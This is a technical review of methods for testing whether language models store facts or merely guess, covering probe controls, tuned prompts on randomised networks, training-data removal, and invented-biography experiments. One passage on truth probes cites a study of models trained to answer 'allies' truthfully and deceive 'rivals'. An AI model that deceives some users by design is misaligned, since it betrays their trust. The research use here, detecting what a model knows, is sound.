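Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the control task. They argued that a simple lookup table solves it best, so preferring selective probes means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But memorising is part of knowing a language, as when people learn words. They also rejected the distinction between a probe that reads information from a representation and one that learns the task. In their view, the most accurate probe, whatever its size, gives the best estimate of how much information a vector contains about a label.

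They proposed a control function, which keeps the real labels and removes information from the vectors. Write H(T | R) for the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about label T once the probe has seen vector R, and c(R) for the reduced vector. The gain from the full vector is

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

In their experiment, R was the vector that multilingual BERT gives a word in its sentence, and c(R) was either a fixed fastText vector for the word or a vector that only identified the word. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of 11 languages. In theory the gain can't be negative, because computing c(R) from R can't add information, so the negative results came from imperfect probes trained on limited data.

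Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under the same theory, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence itself, because they almost certainly preserve the whole sentence. The total information in a vector therefore can't show whether a model knows a fact. If the name "Jean Marais" belongs to only one person, the name determines his native language. A probe with a complete list of people and their languages could read the right answer from any vectors that preserve the name, even those of an untrained network.

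If a probe trained on other people can find the answer for Marais, that would distinguish a model that has stored the fact from one that has not. Pimentel and colleagues call for a measure of how easy information is to extract, which is closer to what someone testing for facts needs. Their objection about memorising also matters less here, because memorising the training subjects doesn't help with new ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that randomising the labels and randomising the vectors are equivalent controls.

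Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a measure of effort. Imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the vectors, using as few bits as possible. In one version of their method, the sender transmits a first small block of labels with no help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next, larger one, and so on. With K possible labels and t labels in the first block, the total length is

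L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector), summed over the later labels,

where each probability p comes from a probe trained on the earlier blocks. A label that the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits, and one that it gave 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. The total is short if the probe needs few examples to predict well.

Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's lowest layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A large probe scored 96.3% on random labels and 93.7% on the real ones, presumably because the real labels depend on the sentence and the random ones don't. But the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer test with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels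 in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

For a fact such as native language, a short description would mean that the probe needs only a few people with known languages before it can read the languages of others. This could be because the model stores native language in an accessible form, or because the probe has learned a shortcut such as "always say French", which also takes very few examples. The tester would therefore still have to compare the description length with that from a control, such as vectors that represent only the name.

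None of these proposals has settled the matter. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the preference for simple probes is still disputed.

### How AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt tune a prompt

Tuning a prompt also uses known facts, but the model still produces the answer. *AutoPrompt* (2020) searches for the best words to put between the subject and the gap, starting with five or seven placeholders. At each step it replaces one placeholder with the word from the model's vocabulary that it estimates would most increase the probability of the gold answers in the training facts. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, but they raised BERT-base's LAMA score from 31.1% to 42.2%. The paper concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

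Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt, which drops the requirement that the prompt consist of words. BERT turns every token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, so a tester can supply vectors that match no word at all. OptiPrompt starts from random vectors, or from those of the words in the hand-written template, and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(o | s, prompt),

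where the sum runs over N training facts with subject s and gold answer o. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. Each relation had 800 training facts and another 200 for checking progress, none of them in LAMA.

OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA. On LAMA-UHN, it scored 38.4%, compared with AutoPrompt's 31.3%. But its five tuned vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, which is easily enough to learn which answers are common. The training facts also shared many of LAMA's patterns.

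### Tuning prompts for a random network

Zhong and colleagues tested how much the prompts could learn from those patterns by tuning them on versions of BERT with randomised parameters. The random-model control randomises every parameter, so the network retains nothing it learned from text. The random-embedding control randomises only the token embeddings and keeps the trained layers above them, so the network can still tell words apart but has lost what it learned about each one.

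These are average scores over LAMA's 41 relations, with the averages for the damaged networks calculated from the results for single relations:

| Prompt | Trained BERT-base | Random embeddings | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |

OptiPrompt got about one in six answers right from a network that contained no factual knowledge. Nearly all of these correct answers were the most common answer for their relation, so the score is close to the 17.3% achieved by always giving the most common answer in the training data. The main exception was the relation for languages that people used, where the network answered "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it alternated between the two at random or had learned to associate them with people's names.

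With random embeddings, the prompts could also use words in the subject's name. OptiPrompt scored 45.8% on "member of", where the most common answer accounts for only 2.2%.

Zhong and colleagues presume that AutoPrompt scored zero on the random model because a random network makes its search harder, so the zero may not mean that its prompts learn nothing from the training facts. On the trained model, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Using each method's random-model score as g could therefore mislead. It would give k = 0.42 for AutoPrompt and 0.38 for OptiPrompt, reversing their order.

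For "position held", the search put the words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" between the subject and the gap. With this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" to every "position held" question in LAMA. The prompt scored 27.2%, against 8.0% for the hand-written template, but its score did not depend on who the subjects were. This happened even though the search excluded prompts that contained gold answers or proper nouns. Jiang and colleagues' automatically paraphrased prompts have a milder form of the problem. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

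A random model's score underestimates the guess rate if tuning works better on the trained model. A trained model also has its own associations with names, which the prompt can combine with the common answers. To find more of the patterns in the training facts, Zhong and colleagues retrained the damaged networks instead of only tuning a prompt. The average score rose to 21% for the random model and 26% for the model with random embeddings. Using 0.26 as the guess rate g for OptiPrompt lowers k to 0.31.

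*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives another reason not to rely on a single control. Its tuned prompts scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below their score on real ones. By that measure they were the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn those labels equally well from any representations.

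### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then used their split of LAMA to ask whether tuned prompts also help with facts that are hard to predict from the training data. The hard facts are those that the Naive Bayes classifier and both retrained networks got wrong.

| LAMA facts | Hand-written | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,546 easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
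| 23,493 hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All 34,039 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scored 26.7 points higher than the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on hard ones, so most of its advantage could have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training data and at eliciting facts from BERT.

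The 8.7 points are reasonable evidence that OptiPrompt does more than repeat common answers, since none of the three guessing systems could get those questions right. But they don't mean that BERT knows another 8.7% of the hard facts. Almost 40% of the gain comes from religion, continent and citizenship, where the hand-written templates tend to produce the wrong type of answer. BERT's score on hard citizenship facts rose from 0% to 39.0%. A prompt that merely makes BERT name a country will bring out stored facts, but it will also let BERT guess the country from the person's name.

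Single answers have the same ambiguity. OptiPrompt correctly gave Oslo as the place where Francis Hagerup worked, while the hand-written prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. BERT may have stored this fact, or it may have recognised a Scandinavian name and answered with a large city because the prompt had taught it to. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that other systems might predict some of the hard facts from the training data, and that the split can't show how BERT reached any one answer.

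The split can also make a tuned prompt look worse than it is. Many common answers are in the easy set, so a prompt that has learned to favour them will make more mistakes on the hard set. On native language, AutoPrompt scored 48.9% on the hard facts, well below the hand-written prompt's 64.4%. BERT's parameters were the same for both prompts, so it hadn't lost any facts. BERT may also have stored many of the facts in the easy set rather than guessed them.

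### Probes for facts and truth in newer models

Trained probes remain a common way to look for knowledge in large models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains a "knowledge probe" to pick the right option from a model's internal state. When the probe succeeds, the paper treats the model as having that knowledge in readable form. With four options, a probe that chose at random would still be right on about a quarter of the questions.

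*LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, then uses its average score on right answers as a measure of retained knowledge. A probe that gave every answer 0.9 would score 0.9 on this measure, so the average for wrong answers matters just as much.

The wording of the answers can also help a probe. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a classifier on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, using six surface features, including length, hedging words and the number of negations. The classifier identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. *DePass* (2025) reports that truth probes on TruthfulQA and another dataset often exceed 90% in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure knowledge. But a truth probe on this test should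 have to beat a classifier that sees only the wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a different task, replacing the model's internal states with counts of short character sequences in the text.

The most informative recent control for facts about people and places is in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). Earlier researchers had trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict places' coordinates and historical figures' years of death. Barenholtz used the same datasets, with nearly 40,000 places and 37,500 people, but replaced the model's states with the average of static vectors for the words in each name. These probes explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates and 42–57% of the variation in year of death, compared with 88–91% for the Llama-2 probes.

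The averaged word vectors serve as a guessing baseline because they capture what names are usually associated with, including regions and periods. Much of what a probe can read from Llama-2 about a person's dates may therefore reflect the name. The model's advantage was mostly in choosing the right country or century, and none of the systems ordered places well within a country or people well within a century.

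Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. This is a strong objection to the claim that the models must contain something like a map or a timeline. But it isn't evidence that they guess, because an article's vector comes from text about that particular person or place. A model that had stored the same associations would have information about the subject, which counts as knowledge here.

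Gekhman and colleagues used a trained classifier to find hidden facts, and their finding would also benefit from such a control. Two of the four relations they considered hard to guess, manufacturer and record label, may be easier to guess than they assumed. On LAMA, word counts alone get 62% of manufacturers right, and OptiPrompt gets 37.5% of record labels right from a random network. These figures don't apply directly to their results, because they used other questions and ranked candidate answers. Training the same classifier on static vectors for the question and answer would show how well it can rank answers without the model.

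Shortcuts in the text probably don't explain the whole result. The classifier could use them for every model, yet its relative advantage over the model's output probabilities was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

Probes that predict whether a model knows a fact need a similar check. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) made useful predictions of this kind for four large models by applying a small trained layer to vectors from separate text-embedding models, without querying the large model about the fact. So a probe on a model's own states that predicts which questions the model will get right may only be detecting how well known the subject is.

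Random labels also can't reveal whether a truth probe has learned to read the true answer or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer "allies" truthfully and deceive "rivals". If all the training examples come from conversations with allies, the two answers always agree, so a probe could learn to read either one. The same problem can arise with facts if the tester trains only on questions the model gets right. Including questions the model gets wrong provides cases where the two answers differ.

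Testing a probe on a different task can also expose shortcuts specific to one dataset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements carried over to question answering and summarisation. In some of those tests, however, the prompt supplied the relevant information, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer matched the prompt, even if the model had not stored the fact.

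## Controlling what the model was trained on

All the controls so far start with a finished model, so the tester has to work out from its answers what its training text might have contained. A tester who trains the model can choose that text. If the text leaves out someone's birthplace and the model still names the right town, it must have inferred or guessed the answer.

As a control, the tester trains two models on the same text, except that one model's copy leaves out the facts in the test. The accuracy of the model that never read those facts, a₀, replaces the guess rate g in the guessing formula.

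This is the strongest control. The questions keep their real names and wording, so a₀ includes every cue that the second model can use, even those the tester has not thought of. The hard part is making sure that the facts are gone.

### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied whether a model can answer questions in Persian using facts that appeared only in its English training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the earlier data to keep the model's English from getting worse.

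Their test set, SIFT, has 500 facts from 20 relations. They trained further models on altered versions of the Persian text:

- One version lost every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a test fact, which was 0.6% of the text.
- Another lost every sentence that named a test subject (8.5%).
- In another, neutral sentences that named the subject replaced the originals.
- The last lost 7.8% of the text at random but kept every sentence that named a test subject or object. This shows the effect of having less text.

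For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four wrong ones. Oji and colleagues drew one set of wrong answers at random from the relation's other answers and built a hard set from plausible alternatives.

| Training | Accuracy in Persian, hard set | Accuracy in Persian, random set |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% | 61.6% |
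| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with subject and object removed | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced | 28.0% | 35.2% |

Removing random text made almost no difference, so the fall from 46.6% to 32.4% must come from removing the sentences about the subjects. With the hard set, the formula gives k = (0.466 − 0.324) / (1 − 0.324) = 0.21. This is the share of facts that the model knew because of the Persian text, since both models were trained on the same English text.

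Removing only the sentences with both subject and object gives a lower figure, k = 0.11, but many of the facts seem to have survived. The model still got 30.1% of the Persian questions right when it had failed the English version, compared with 24.4% after the removal of all sentences mentioning the subjects. Oji and colleagues suspect that it pieced facts together from documents that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another. To find the sentences to delete for Einstein and physics, they had to search for ten combinations of Persian spellings and synonyms.

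Removing every mention of a subject makes its name unfamiliar to the model, which may change how the model guesses, as with invented subjects. The baseline a₀ may therefore be too low with this broad removal, while it is probably too high with the narrow one.

The researchers wanted to know whether knowledge transfers from English to Persian. After the broad removal, the model got 39.9% of the Persian questions right when it had answered the English version correctly, 15.5 points more than when it hadn't. They take this as a sign of limited transfer, because the gap was only 3.4 points for the model trained on English alone. But some facts are easy to guess in both languages, which would also produce a gap. The comparison with the English-only model doesn't rule this out, because that model had no Persian training and so couldn't have learned to guess from Persian spellings of names. A model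 trained only on Persian text without the test subjects would be a better comparison. Oji and colleagues trained a Persian-only model, but without removing the test subjects from its text.

The model scored higher on subjects that the English text mentioned often, which is somewhat better evidence of transfer. It scored close to the English-only model's 26% on subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46–51% on those with 100,000 to 10 million. Guesses from the name wouldn't obviously depend on the number of mentions, though famous subjects may also have easier answers.

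### Hard and random wrong answers

Suppose a question asks where a poet with a Persian name was born, and the answer is Shiraz. If the wrong answers are Paris, Tokyo, Chicago and Cairo, a model that only recognises the name as Persian will choose Shiraz every time. If they are Isfahan, Tabriz, Mashhad and Kerman, the same model will be right one time in five.

More generally, suppose a model can tell which of the five answers fit the cue and picks one of those at random. If each wrong answer has a probability r of fitting the cue, the guess rate is

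g = [1 − (1 − r)⁵] / (5r).

If the wrong answers are drawn at random, r might be 0.1, which gives g = 0.82. If all the wrong answers fit the cue, r = 1 and g falls to 0.2.

The effect was large when Oji and colleagues asked in English about the 114 SIFT facts on Persian-related subjects. The model whose Persian text lacked these subjects scored 21.1% with the hard set, almost exactly chance, but their other figures imply that it scored about 51% with the random set. A tester who had only the random set and assumed g = 0.2 would conclude that the model knew 39% of these facts, while the hard set suggests that it knew about 1%.

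The choice of wrong answers also matters when the tester has measured a₀. For what the Persian text added, the formula gives k = 0.33 with the random set and 0.21 with the hard set. Subtracting a₀ should already have removed guesses based on names, so the difference may come from partial knowledge. A model that has read that someone was Iranian, but not where they were born, can rule out Paris and Tokyo but not Isfahan.

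Hard sets have weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the wrong answers for SIFT, and a native Persian speaker checked them. For Iranian musicians who play several instruments, it was told to use only Western instruments as wrong answers, so a guesser could easily pick the Iranian one. For capitals, the wrong answers included the country's largest other cities, which a guesser may pick more often than the capital. The true guess rate can therefore be above or below 20%.

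### Biographies with random facts

Real names carry cues, so a model can often guess a fact that the tester has removed. To avoid this, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Most of the models had 124 million parameters. These models could know the answers because they had read about the people, whereas a model that had already been trained on other text could only guess.

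Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's names, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer independently, with every option equally likely, so a person called Giovanni is no more likely than anyone else to come from a particular city. With n possible answers, the guess rate is therefore exactly 1/n, even for a model that guesses from names.

| Fact | Possible answers | Guess rate, whole answer | Guess rate, first token |
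|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% | 8.3% |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| University | 300 | 0.33% | 37.0% |
| Field of study | 100 | 1% | 4.0% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.38% | 1.5% |
| Employer's city | Depends on employer | 13.7% | 14.8% |

The employer's city is an exception because the employer determines it, and 13.7% of the companies are in New York. The last column shows how a small scoring choice can raise the guess rate. Many university names share their opening words, such as "University of", so a guesser would score 37% instead of 0.33% if the tester checked only the first token.

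Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, the model scored 9.7%. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, it scored 96.6%. Guessing would have scored 2.7% on average.

The model had stored the facts despite the 9.7% result, since it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. A trained classifier could hardly find the employer in the model's internal states until just before the biography stated it. The model had apparently linked the employer to facts earlier in the text, which are missing from a question that gives only the name.

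The model also had enough capacity to store the facts. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), used controlled data to estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is roughly 250 million bits for this model. The five independent facts about each person take up about 47 bits, or 4.7 million bits for all 100,000 people.

Another experiment added biographies of 100,000 other people, five per person in varied wording. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Changing some facts in the training text can therefore affect how well a model answers questions about other facts, which is a good reason to include a control like the random removal in the Persian study.

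Another limitation of random biographies is that the names in them don't predict any other facts. Training on them therefore doesn't teach a model to guess from names, and the results can't show how much a model trained on real text does so. A tester could restore a cue, for example by giving 80% of the people called Giovanni an Italian birthplace, and then check when the model follows it.

### The stage when a model knows only the common answers

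In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow a small model through training. They tested its knowledge of each person with wording it had never seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

The model learned in three stages. It first quickly learned how often each answer occurs. Its performance then stayed flat for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau.

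During the plateau, the model knows the answer prior and nothing about anyone in particular. Its expected loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, is the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o), summed over all answers o.

If n answers are equally likely, a model that knows only how often each answer occurs should have a loss of ln n. Zucchet and colleagues drew birthplaces from 800 cities, so such a model should have a loss of ln 800 = 6.68 and an accuracy of 1/800, or 0.125%. If the answers were languages, with French at 60% and ten others at 4% each, the loss would be 1.59.

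Because the names are random, a loss below this baseline shows that the model has learned something about individuals. If the names were real, a model could get below the baseline by guessing from the name.

The loss also doesn't show how many facts a model knows. If the loss on birthplaces falls by half, to 3.34, the model may know half of the birthplaces with certainty and nothing about the rest, or it may have narrowed every birthplace down to about 28 cities. Its accuracy would be about 50% in the first case and under 4% in the second, so the tester should report both loss and accuracy.

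Zucchet and colleagues also looked at which words the model drew on when predicting an answer. Early in training, it paid little attention to the person's name compared with the words around it, but attention to the name grew during the plateau. When they trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. A model seems to need a way of looking up the name before it can learn much about the person.

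As the model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in the training text. It was less confident about them than about people who were, but its predictions no longer followed the answer prior. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact, even when names give no clue to the answer.

### Adding invented facts to a larger model

Training a large model from scratch for each test would be very expensive. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) instead started with partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued the normal training but inserted 120 passages written by GPT-4 about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under Zorgon and Calidus. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the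 same words, or ten times in different words.

The 1,800 test items were sentences with the ending missing. Some came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. Chang and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of the right ending changed from its value before the model was first trained on the passage.

That starting value accounts for guessing, which matters even for invented facts. In one item, the model must name the moon of Mars that took part in a historic agreement. Mars has only two moons, so a model that has never read the passage has a good chance of guessing the answer, Deimos.

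Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right endings rose, then fell as it trained on other text. The gains were largest for sentences copied from the passages and smallest for items that combined several statements. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more each time than the smaller one. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods ended at about the same level.

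These sudden rises are strong evidence that the models learned from the passages, but they don't show that the models know the facts, because an ending whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% is still very unlikely to be the model's answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what the models would write. Reading the passage may also have made "Deimos" more likely in any sentence about Mars and diplomacy. Asking the same question about a different invented government would show how much of the gain depends on the subject.

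### Estimating the effect of word counts without retraining

If a tester can search a model's training text but can't retrain the model, statistical methods can estimate what retraining would show. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used such methods on 32 models of the same general type as BERT. They tested whether a model gives the answer that most often appears in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the question. Such a model might say, for example, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

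A correlation between a model's answers and how often words appear together in its training text can't show whether the model knows a fact or is guessing. Paris and France share 31,535 sentences in the training text partly because Paris is the capital of France. Elazar and colleagues therefore added prompts that call for the same type of answer but mean something else, such as "Safari was sold to" alongside "Safari is a product of".

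For each subject and prompt, they compared the object that shares the most sentences with the subject to the runner-up. For Safari, these were Apple with 269 sentences and Google with 256. They sorted the pairs into bands z by the number of shared sentences and calculated

effect = Σ [P(model answers o | o is most frequent, z) − P(model answers o | o is not, z)] P(z), summed over the bands.

The effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. An average over 25 retrained copies of BERT-base combined very different results for different relations, from almost zero for occupation to 57.7 points for manufacturer. Models with random parameters and a simulated model that always gave the right answer showed almost no effect.

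Elazar and colleagues also estimated the effect of being the most frequent object for the prompt's wording, regardless of the subject. This effect was 12.4 points for BERT-base. In a version of RoBERTa they trained, the wording had a larger effect (16.6 points) than the subject (5.8 points). An estimate for one model may therefore not apply to another.

They take these effects as evidence that the models rely on shallow associations. The models probably do to some extent, but the added prompts may exaggerate how much. Some of these prompts only insert "not", as in "Paris is not the capital of", and BERT often overlooks "not" even when it has stored the fact. Others have no stored answer. If BERT has never read about a sale of Safari, "Apple" is a sensible guess and doesn't show that BERT ignores the relation in ordinary questions. The method also assumes that the researchers have measured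 everything that affects both the word counts and the answers, an assumption they acknowledge they can't test.

Answers based on sentences that mention both the person and the place are also harder to classify than guesses from names. A model that gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace has stored something about him in particular, but not where he was born.

Oji and colleagues came close to the experiment that Elazar and colleagues considered impractical, though with a small model. Removing the sentences that contained both subject and object lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with the hard set and 7.4 with the random set. But many of those sentences presumably also stated the fact. To separate the effect of seeing the two together from the effect of seeing the fact stated, a tester would have to remove only the sentences that mention both without saying how they are related.

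## Sorting single answers into recall, heuristic and guess

Most of the controls described so far estimate how many of a model's right answers were guesses, but not which ones. Researchers who study how a network retrieves facts need to know which ones, because they examine the network as it produces individual answers. If many of those answers are guesses, the researchers may mistake how the network guesses for how it recalls facts.

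Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior) to find clean examples. It runs three tests on each answer and sorts the answer into one of four classes. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, using seven relations such as place of birth, citizenship and field of work. Each model needs its own set of examples because models differ in what they have stored and how they guess.

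### The three tests

The tester asks, in this order:

1. Is the answer a fact of the right type? After "was born in", a place name passes and "the" fails.
2. Is it stable? An answer passes if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. An answer that makes the top three for only one wording counts as a guess.
3. Does it come from a stored fact or from a cue? Two filters adapted from LAMA-UHN look for name cues. A third checks whether the answer is among the model's top ten when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. The tester also looks up how popular the subject is, and assumes that the model could have stored the fact if the subject's Wikipedia page had an average view count above 1,000 in 2019.

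These are the four classes, with examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Class | Subjects | Example | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text (fails test 1) | Taken from Wikipedia sentences | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork (fails test 2) | Obscure subjects from LAMA | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 |
| Heuristic recall (stable, with one type of cue) | Invented | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 |
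| Exact recall (stable, no cue found, correct) | Popular subjects from LAMA | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

For the question about Joseph Clay, where the gold answer is Philadelphia, "Ohio" was the model's second choice and made the top three for only one wording. "Singapore" made the top three for seven wordings of the question about Thomas Ong, and none of the filters found a cue.

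PRISM leaves out ambiguous cases, including answers that rank in the top three for two to four wordings and correct answers about popular people whose names suggest the answer. The numbers in the table therefore don't show how often GPT-2 XL recalls facts and how often it guesses. The 1,322 examples of exact recall cover only 191 different facts, because each stable answer appears in several wordings.

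Saynova and colleagues chose the thresholds for stability by inspecting examples, and they expect small changes to make little difference. But requiring an answer to be in the top three for at least five wordings is much stricter for some relations than for others. Place of birth had only five wordings, so an answer had to be in the top three for all of them. Country of origin had 16, so an answer needed to do this for less than a third. Some wordings are also nearly identical, such as "is originally from" and "was originally from", so agreement between them is weak evidence of stability.

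The filters also miss some cases, as the earlier results on invented subjects showed. One of the examples of exact recall is that shibuya-kei, a style of music, was created in Japan. GPT-2 XL may have learned this, or it may have guessed from the Japanese-sounding name.

### What agreement across wordings rules out

The stability test works well against random guesses. Suppose a model picks three of ten countries at random for each wording of a question. Each country has a 1.1% chance of being picked for at least five of six wordings, so roughly one subject in ten will have a stable answer by luck. With 100 countries to choose from, this would almost never happen.

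Suppose a model has learned that certain names are Japanese, and puts Japan in its top three 90% of the time when a question contains one. It will give a stable answer for 89% of people with such names, even though it has stored nothing about them. Agreement across wordings can rule out a random guess, but not a guess based on a cue that appears in every wording.

Asking the same question many times doesn't reliably show that a model knows the answer either, because it can give the same wrong answer each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the model's most likely answer to each question plus 15 sampled answers. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors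 or slightly more.

They then tested error-detection methods using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. A method that measures disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Part of this gap follows from how self-consistent errors are defined, since a measure of disagreement can't flag answers that always agree. But a classifier trained on the model's internal states also did worse on self-consistent errors.

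Comparing answers with those of a second model can help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The comparison may work less well for name cues, because two models that both associate "Ceccaldi" with Italy will make the same mistake.

Agreement may be even less informative for models that reason before they answer. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

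A right answer to only one wording of a question is harder to interpret. PRISM counts it as a guess, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* would count the fact as accessible. Matched invented subjects could show how often a single success happens by luck.

### Page views as a substitute for training text

PRISM uses page views because the tester usually can't search a model's training text. How well page views substitute for that search depends on the range of subjects. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024.

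| Subjects | Average rank correlation between page views and mentions |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 |
| The 1,000 mentioned most | 0.41 |
| The 1,000 mentioned least | 0.10 |

For rarely mentioned people, the correlation was 0.003. But the sample included only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of 5,000 subjects for each type. Leaving out the middle makes the overall correlation higher than it would be in a random sample, and the narrow range within each group makes the other two correlations lower. Page views therefore seem good enough to tell very famous subjects from very obscure ones, but unreliable for subjects near a threshold, such as Thomas Ong, whose score of 1,418 only just passes PRISM's test.

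*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.34 between page views and how often things appeared in a sample of Wikipedia text, which also suggests caution.

Page views also measure interest in a subject, not whether the training text states a particular fact about it. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer is a closer measure of that. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and indexed nearly every mention of each subject, including indirect ones such as "the team". On PopQA, their models scored 7.4% overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared in the same passage. Some of that gap may be because those questions were easier.

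### The audit of CounterFact

Saynova and colleagues used their filters to check CounterFact, a popular set of facts that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for studying how models store and recall knowledge. Meng's team based their conclusions about recall on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Later studies used many of the same prompts and treated correct answers as recalled facts.

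The filters found a possible cue for 510 of the 1,209. The wording alone suggested the answer for 335, the person's name did for 155 (as with Giuseppe Angeli and Italy), and both did for 20. A further check found 365 prompts whose answers GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised, because their subjects had a popularity score below 1,000.

The two groups overlap:

| Subject's popularity | Cue found | No cue found | Total |
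|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

That leaves 478 prompts, or about 40% of the original set, as likely examples of exact recall. Some of these could still be random guesses, because Saynova and colleagues couldn't apply the stability test to CounterFact, which has only one wording for each fact.

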